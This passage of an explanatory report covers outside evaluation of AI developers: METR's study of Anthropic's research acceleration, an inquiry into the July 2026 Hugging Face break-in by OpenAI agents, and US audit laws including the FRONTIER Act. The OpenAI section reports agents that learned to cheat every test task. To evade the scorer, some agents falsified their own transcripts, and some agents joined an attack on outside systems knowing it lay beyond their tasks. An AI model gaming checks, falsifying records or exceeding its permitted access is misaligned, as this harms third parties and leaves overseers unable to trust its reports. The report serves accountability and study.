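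As Bak-Coleman also objects, AEF-1 cannot remove an evaluator's worry about losing future access. The Forum partly addresses this in its letter by asking for protection against retaliation. If Anthropic ended its arrangement with METR, METR's donors would keep it running but could not restore its access.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Leaders of other companies have also supported outside assessment. The Forum's letter cites posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI as examples of the industry's calls for embedded evaluators. Executives of Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the September pledge, which NPR describes as voluntary, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

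The pledge does not specify evaluators' access or publication rights. Its wording could cover both an evaluator in Anthropic's first tier, who needs the company's approval to publish, and one in the third tier with METR's rights.

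## What two investigations inside AI companies established

Before OpenAI and Anthropic settled these terms, METR had already begun investigations inside both companies. At OpenAI, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days investigating the Hugging Face break-in. At Anthropic, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Both teams learned things that outsiders could not have found out, but readers can check less of the Anthropic investigation than of the OpenAI one.

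The Anthropic study was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it, as Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Under the programme, Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information. In the study, it could remove any non-public information, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended significantly on it.

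### What METR examined at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. McCandlish said the answer matters for safety because the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow. Outsiders find that pace hard to judge because most of the relevant research happens inside a few companies.

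The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a small team that reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, records of training compute (the computing power used to train models), staffing data and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*), but the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, 2026).

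The data covered three recent models that the public could not use, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. They noticeably affected the estimate.

### How much faster the models improved

Anthropic tracks its models with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale. Epoch AI's method resembles the scoring of school exams in which pupils sit different papers. It gives each model an ability, *C*. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The model's predicted score is then

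1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

so a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Software finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together. Researchers can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones, which lets them follow progress over several years.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

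The interval covers the uncertainty within one method of calculation. Lorica reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean very little had changed. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Other companies may have sped up less than Anthropic. But outsiders normally see those companies' models only after release, so a combined trend may also miss some of their latest progress.

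The ratio depends as much on the earlier period as on the later one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reservations, including that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the example above, if the normal rate had been 12 points a year instead of 10, the ratio would be about 1.6. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, such as problems with a definite answer, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at messier work.

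METR concluded overall that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. This judgement drew on more than the index and was not unanimous. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes it to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

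Some acceleration therefore seems likely, but "twice as fast" is not a precise measurement. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says he thinks the internal models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. He concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that reading. The distinction matters because a faster pace would keep widening the gap with the old trend, while a single jump might never happen again.

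### How much of the change was due to AI

METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance, and thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It was confident that Anthropic had not sped up simply by increasing its training compute more quickly.

The 80 per cent is a share of the acceleration, not of all the research. If progress now runs at twice its old rate, the simplest reading is that AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0. Without AI, Anthropic would then be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. People were still doing much of the work. Staff told METR that AI advanced research mainly by helping people rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

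Employees' own estimates of how much AI helped were far higher. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the most capable internal model reported being, on average, around 12 times as productive as without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish on shared machines.

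METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further. It saw no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it said it was not confident in this conclusion. The conclusion matters for forecasting AI, but readers have almost no way to check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz.

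### What a reader can check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and says that the table and its notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were difficult to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

The following table sorts METR's main conclusions by how far an outsider can test them.

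| METR's conclusion | What a reader can check | What the reader has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores are rising 1.9 times as fast | The interval, the results of other analyses and the trend among public models | The scores of unreleased models |
| Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | Very little, except against outside estimates of Anthropic's computing power | Anthropic's internal figures and METR's reading of them |
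| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | The staff polls, which METR considers very weak evidence | How METR weighed the interviews and internal data |
| No significant bottleneck is visible for the next 12 months | Almost nothing | The redacted analysis |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast overall | Whether this fits the published index results | How METR combined those results with the redacted evidence |

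Readers therefore have the most evidence about the speed of progress and much less about its causes and its future. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit the pieces together, even though they had seen everything. A second team with the same records might have reached a different figure.

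Mowshowitz writes that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher in the Hugging Face inquiry, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR's judgement merely reflected its expectations. But METR also disclosed that one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic.

### Anthropic's reasons for the redactions

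Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and might show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He said he thought Anthropic had made the right choice, but that the company was still weighing the trade-off.

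The argument is persuasive for research methods. If a particular way of using AI agents had doubled the speed of one stage of training, a competitor could copy it. The argument is weaker for estimates of the size of the speedup, since a number alone wouldn't show a competitor how to achieve it. KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Those could still help a competitor if they showed which part of the work had gained most, but readers can't tell whether that was the reason for the limits.

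Anthropic did not suppress the main conclusion, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. It is hard to say whether publication was against the company's interests. The finding supported Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, but it also showed that Anthropic was going faster. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and rapid progress may well attract investors.

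### Two versions of the August risk report

METR also reviewed part of a report that Anthropic published in August on the risks of its models. METR used a private version of the report and other non-public data, so it could compare what Anthropic told the public with what the company had written in private.

Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this, along with the company's disclosure that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production software.

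The private version was less definite, as Brinsa describes. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

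The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but presented as settled something that the company considered uncertain. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration that was occurring, which nobody could have established from the public version alone.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

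Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in her response to the assessment. She thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules. She presented this as her reading of the policy and her colleagues' findings, not as a finding of the assessment.

METR had been more critical of Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought the argument had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration. By November, METR had evidence of such acceleration.

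### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July, but made three visits.

After their first report to OpenAI, they returned on 5 and 6 August to clarify how the company had compiled the data it gave them and to run more experiments. They noted in their second report that the data were incomplete, so OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts and invited them back on 15 and 16 August.

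On the third visit, the investigators also corrected a mistake. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the agents' messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was usually the name of an agent that had organised much of the other agents' work. If the investigators had published after the first visit, they might have reported that agent as a project stage.

### The records and the AI agents that read them

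The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on their shared board. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 583 hours, or more than 14 working weeks, to look through them. The investigators also had about 1,300 long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on other AI agents. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI during the investigation.

This method is better for finding examples of something than for counting how often it happened. AI agents can search a huge record for examples, and people can then read them and decide what they mean. But every misclassified message changes a count. For instance, the investigators combined attempts to trick the test's automatic scorer with attempts to tamper with logs because their software was poor at telling the two apart.

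The investigators also used small random samples. In one sample of 30 agents' records, nine agents (30 per cent) had received work that originated with the coordinator, either directly or through others. With so few records, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 49 per cent, but the coordinator clearly mattered.

The agents had been trying to alter some of the evidence, their own transcripts, because they assumed that the scorer would read them for signs of cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated were false in places, recording one command where the agent had run another. All the falsification they saw was on a small scale, but the 7 per cent covers only what they detected, and more successful falsification would have been harder to notice.

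### What the inquiry found and what it left out

The inquiry's main contribution was to explain how the attack developed. According to Greenblatt's summary for Redwood Research (2026), within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any task in the test, including those with no solution. They then spent days trying to disguise the cheating, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents probably did not need the disguise. As the investigators understood it, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to evade, so their first method would have worked. Hugging Face could not see any of this, including the evidence in the transcripts that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

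OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It defined the relevant period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The following subjects were out of scope:

- earlier incidents during training;
- a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure;
- the company's investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence.

The most important exclusion from the OpenAI inquiry was training. According to The Decoder, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. METR wanted those investigations to examine what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and the conditions of use had produced them. The OpenAI inquiry could reveal much about what the agents were trying to do, but very little about why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it.

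The data lacked a small fraction of the agents' communication and other activity even within the period it covered. Many agents stopped working early on 12 July, and the investigators did not know why. They called their answers to OpenAI's seven questions preliminary.

OpenAI wrote its own account, which drew partly on the outside inquiry. The investigators did not see that account before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of their job. Readers therefore can't treat the inquiry as a check on OpenAI's account, even if the two agree. OpenAI also commented on the investigators' draft, and they changed its structure, emphasis and tone in places as a result.

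### What entry added in each case

Outsiders already had a rough idea of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Besides the 1.7 in the Haiku system card, the company had published an estimate of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) analyzed Anthropic's public statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could get done.

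Kwa's estimate depended on assumptions he could not test from outside, including that each line of the new code was as good and as concise as the old. If AI used twice as many lines for the same job, eight times the code would represent only four times the work. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion, and no one else had checked the mathematics. A company's overall progress also does not speed up by the same factor as its researchers' productivity.

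METR's visit therefore helped more with investigating why Anthropic had sped up than with establishing that it had. METR could examine the compute records and the unreleased models, and compare the private risk report with the public one, but the visit did not give it a reliable way to separate AI's contribution from everything else that had changed. More access might not have solved that problem, because Anthropic's own researchers had even more data and were also unsure.

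At OpenAI, by contrast, more time and a wider scope would probably have helped. The second and third visits improved the evidence considerably, and training records might have shown whether OpenAI had rewarded similar behaviour before.

The two companies' redactions also had different effects. OpenAI limited the number of direct quotations and removed some figures, but the investigators could still explain their main findings in detail, with examples. Readers can see, for instance, how the agents divided their work and judge whether "coordination" is a fair word for it. At Anthropic, METR had more time and a broader view of the company, but readers mostly received its conclusions.

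McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The analysis would be most useful if it contained some of the evidence that METR had to leave out. Another estimate close to two would add little independent support on its own, because Anthropic and METR would have worked from much of the same data.

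## Government testing and the laws on outside audits

METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions because it had access by agreement. A government can demand access by law, but CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, also relies on agreements with developers. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, and those audits don't begin until 2028. For now, subpoenas and lawsuits are the main ways to make an unwilling company hand over evidence.

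### What CAISI does

In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had made similar agreements in 2024, renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's AI policy. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including tests of unreleased models.

The tests concern national security. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main subjects. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings with specialists from across the government, a combination few private testers could offer.

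This focus leaves out most everyday harms, such as biased advice or dangerous replies to distressed users. Hatheway also doubts CAISI's independence, because it calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Although CAISI doesn't need the developers' money, it needs their models, so it has some of METR's reasons to stay on good terms with them.

CAISI also has little power. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* puts CAISI's staff at fewer than 200 and describes the agreements as commitments that companies can abandon at any time. CAISI can't subpoena records or block a release, and Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In spring 2026, the White House pushed out its new director, the former Anthropic researcher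 Collin Burns, after four days. Officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His quick removal suggests that CAISI's testers may come under political pressure, even if their methods are sound.

CAISI has published some of its findings, including a 2024 joint report with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But for many of the 40 evaluations, the public doesn't know which models CAISI tested or how they did.

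If a model does badly, the developer decides whether to fix it, delay it or release it anyway. Other parts of the government can go further. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the government ordered the company to cut off access to it, citing national security. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, describes the dispute in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Anthropic said the technique that had alarmed officials was not dangerous and objected that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. It is unclear whether a CAISI test played any part in the order, and outsiders could not check either side's claims.

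### The June order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing advanced models before release. According to R&D World (2026), it asks developers to give the government access for "up to 30 days" before they release a model to other trusted partners. The review is voluntary and applies to models with strong hacking abilities, as measured by a classified benchmark. The order left the administration to define which models it covers.

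Thirty days include about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 that AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer has a commercial reason to offer less. R&D World cites a tracker in which the median gap between a leading developer's major releases was 49 days in 2026, so a full review would take more than half of that time.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised a testing framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the measurements or the date when companies would start using the framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes it as a framework for testing hacking capabilities, which is much narrower than a general safety review. The document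 was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Whether government tests should be secret

Some secrecy is necessary. A realistic test of hacking ability may contain working attacks on software that people still use, and a test of whether a model can help with nuclear or biological weapons may depend on classified knowledge. If the government published the questions, developers could train their models on them. Companies may also be more willing to hand over an unreleased model that lacks safeguards if they know competitors won't read the results.

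Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the government has to classify some details of its AI testing. But in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), he objects that it has hidden the whole process, including which companies take part, who the evaluators are and what criteria they use. Independent scholars therefore can't check whether the evaluators are competent or their assumptions are sound. People may also suspect that a company passed because of its political connections, or failed for lack of them.

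Londoño recommends withholding only information that would help an attacker. Under that rule, it seems right to publish the list of participants and the definition of a covered model, since neither would help anyone break into a server. The passing score is a harder case, because a developer might adjust a model to fall just below it. But the companies being tested may well know the score already, in which case withholding it only keeps it from the public.

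The government could publish the name of each model it tests, the dates and conditions of the test, and a broad conclusion, while keeping the questions and any working attacks secret. There is a precedent in the 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which published results from government testing of a commercial model. Readers would still have to trust the government's conclusion, but they could check whether a company's claim to have passed a federal test referred to the model they use.

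### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have internal safety controls and a board committee to oversee them, and to work with an outside "auditor or evaluator".

Because of the "or" in that phrase, a company could hire an auditor to check whether its staff follow the safety rules, or a red team to attack one model for a week, and describe either as meeting the pledge. The company also chooses the outsider and negotiates the terms. OpenAI's four November agreements, which ITPro reports the company linked to the Accord, already differ considerably in access and publication rights.

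The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force of its own, though Trump called it "morally binding". But a company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the pledge could face a claim under federal and state laws against deceiving consumers. California is already making a similar argument against OpenAI over the company's other safety promises.

### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computational operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover their use of third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

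SB 53 does not require an outside audit. The developer chooses and pays any evaluator it uses, and decides what the evaluator may see. It can also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the nature of the redactions and justify them. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The state could act against a company that falsely claimed outsiders had tested a model, but a company that truthfully reported a very limited test would have complied with the law.

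New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on disclosure and does not require outside audits. Large developers will have to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can sue companies that make false statements or fail to report.

Illinois went further with SB 315. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance with its safeguards for the most advanced models. Large developers face the first audits in 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic took part in negotiating the bill, which may explain why the industry resisted it less than other state bills. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that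 similar state laws could create a national standard before Congress acts.

A compliance audit can show whether a developer kept its commitments, but not whether those commitments were adequate. Suppose a developer's framework says it will test every new model for hacking ability before release. An auditor could find from dated records that the company had skipped the test for one model, which an outsider with an API account could not establish. But if the company had run a very easy test on every model, the auditor might correctly report full compliance.

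Two California bills aimed to develop AI auditing as a profession. SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, originally proposed that the attorney general recognise private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary and would have helped developers defend themselves against injury lawsuits. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register where AI auditors would enrol and people could report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill had become law by the start of 2026.

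SB 813, as introduced, would have given developers a reason to seek certification, because it reduced their risk of losing a lawsuit. That protection would also have given them a reason to prefer a lenient certifier. AB 1405 concerned the conduct of auditors and did not itself require developers to hire one.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to be audited twice a year by independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). CAISI would have licensed these private organizations. The draft would also have given CAISI $100 million a year and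 what the Institute for Law & AI calls a quasi-regulatory role, and moved it out of the standards agency where it now sits.

A single bill on so many subjects would have had to go through up to eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills carrying most of the package passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan as a co-sponsor.

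The FRONTIER Act would create two outside checks that apply only to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The table draws on the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in 36 months | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in 36 months |
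| Main question | Did the developer follow its own published framework? | Do the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level? |
| Who chooses the outsider | The developer, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The developer, from a pool of licensed IVOs |
| Timing | Every year | Ongoing |
| Who gets the report | The public gets a redacted version; federal officials and participating state attorneys general also receive the report | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
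| Who can seek penalties | The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general, up to $1 million per violation per day | The same officials, up to the same amount |

IVOs would have much better access than most current evaluators. They could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. The largest developers would always need an IVO, so they could not keep IVOs out of their offices by letting a contract expire, as they can with embedded evaluators.

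An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would need written findings and could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making fresh findings. The developer could demand a hearing and then go to court. Anyone who violated an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

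This would establish what happens when a model does badly, at least for the most serious dangers. It would also be the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who used it would have to give written reasons that a court could review.

### What an IVO would have to decide

The bill defines acceptable mitigation by comparing a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. In its simplest form, the condition is

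expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe

Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $100 billion in benefits, and the only catastrophe it foresees would cost $1 trillion. On this simple reading, the model would pass if the catastrophe's probability was below 10 per cent. Many people would consider a 9 per cent chance of that intolerable however useful the model was, especially since the victims might not be the people who benefited. The Under Secretary could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments, but the definition allows a very profitable model to be more dangerous than a less useful one.

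An IVO would also struggle to estimate the probability. Outside testers can count how often a model fails on their own prompts, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so two honest IVOs could easily produce estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as only harm from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition excludes most of the harms to chatbot users discussed earlier. If bad replies contributed to 100 suicides in 100 separate conversations, each would be a separate incident, so an IVO could find that a developer met every requirement without examining any of those deaths.

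The Hugging Face attack would not have met the threshold either, unless the damage was far greater than anyone has reported. But the bill also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the government. These include losing control of a model, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in.

### The case for IVOs

Hadfield, who helped develop the idea of IVOs with colleagues at the nonprofit Fathom, argues that publishing a safety framework leaves developers "grading their own homework". She compares independent verification to a crash test. She thinks the government should license private testers instead of paying CAISI to do everything, because the necessary tests don't exist yet. Mandatory verification would give METR, Apollo Research and their competitors steady work and attract investment and skilled staff to the field.

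The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) makes a similar case for the draft, arguing that private organisations can adapt faster than a federal regulator. It also favours letting state attorneys general see the non-public reports and share in enforcement, so that the public doesn't depend entirely on one federal department. This is an advantage over CAISI's current agreements, because an administration friendly to a developer could not suppress an unfavourable report by ignoring it.

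Hadfield partly concedes a weakness in the crash-test comparison. Car makers and safety testers agree on the speed, barrier and measurements, but she writes that AI testers still can't say when they have tested enough to call a system safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to decide whether every part of the plan was adequate. The government would therefore need much of the expertise that the private market is supposed to supply.

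Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued at a Washington conference in December that lawmakers should define what an audit would measure before they require one. He suggests using standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Developers would benefit from clear rules, and also from the delay while committees wrote them.

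### Would developers shop for lenient verifiers?

If several IVOs have licences, a developer can choose the one most likely to approve its models. This choice could have a strong effect even if every IVO is honest, as the earlier example of five evaluators showed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, said at the same conference that the state's lawmakers were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

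Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would have to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry and report where their money comes from. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs remained independent. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified did not achieve acceptable mitigation. The IVO could keep its licence by proving that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

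The last rule gives an IVO a good reason to record bad news. But the rule's effect depends on how likely the government is to discover that an approval was wrong. Suppose a lenient IVO approves a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of going ten years without one is 0.99 to the power of 10, or about 90 per cent. If only a catastrophe would expose the IVO, it could probably collect fees for a decade without losing its licence.

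The government would have to check IVOs' work before anything went wrong. Some proposals would give this job to a national audit board. In Gujarat, auditors became more accurate when they were randomly assigned, paid from a central fund, and had their readings rechecked by someone else. The FRONTIER Act requires neither random assignment nor payment from a central fund. It bars a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but it lets the developer pay for the audit, so a strict auditor could still lose a valuable customer.

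The market for IVOs would also be tiny. If five developers met the highest threshold and three IVOs competed for them, an IVO could lose half its business by losing one client. Requiring developers to keep the same IVO for several years would reduce the pressure to please clients, though it might also make the two sides too comfortable with each other.

### Attempts to override state law

The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use the models. In July, the FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban to new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kinds of law the ban was aimed at.

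The FRONTIER Act gives developers a year after enactment to arrange their first compliance audit. If Congress had passed it at the end of 2026, federal audits would have started at about the same time as those in Illinois. If Congress stopped the Illinois audits and then repealed or weakened the federal ones, no outside audit would be mandatory.

Industry groups want one set of national rules. Schruers argues that inconsistent state requirements are particularly expensive for small businesses, though small businesses would not have to hire the auditors required for very large developers. The CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. Most of the estimated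 savings are extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the figure is weak evidence of what it would cost to audit a few very large developers.

Opponents include the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, who credits state lawmakers with protecting the public while Congress has stalled. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the proposed three-year freeze to attack state laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

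Congress has twice declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill also failed. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. In February 2026, the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader to oppose Fiefia's AI transparency bill, and the bill died in the state Senate.

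The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also proposed a policy statement in July 2026 that federal law overrides state AI laws when the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to do this. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the executive branch's actions is a statute. An executive order can tell the Justice Department to sue Illinois, but it can't repeal the state's audit requirement.

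The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026, and Trahan was rewriting it. On 19 November, she outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws, expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. Lawyers would probably still argue over which law is stronger if, for example, a state required more frequent audits but gave auditors less access.

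*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. These could cover the kind of evidence METR examined at Anthropic. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Fiefia and Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, doubted in December that a comprehensive federal AI law would pass within a year.

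### What subpoenas can reveal

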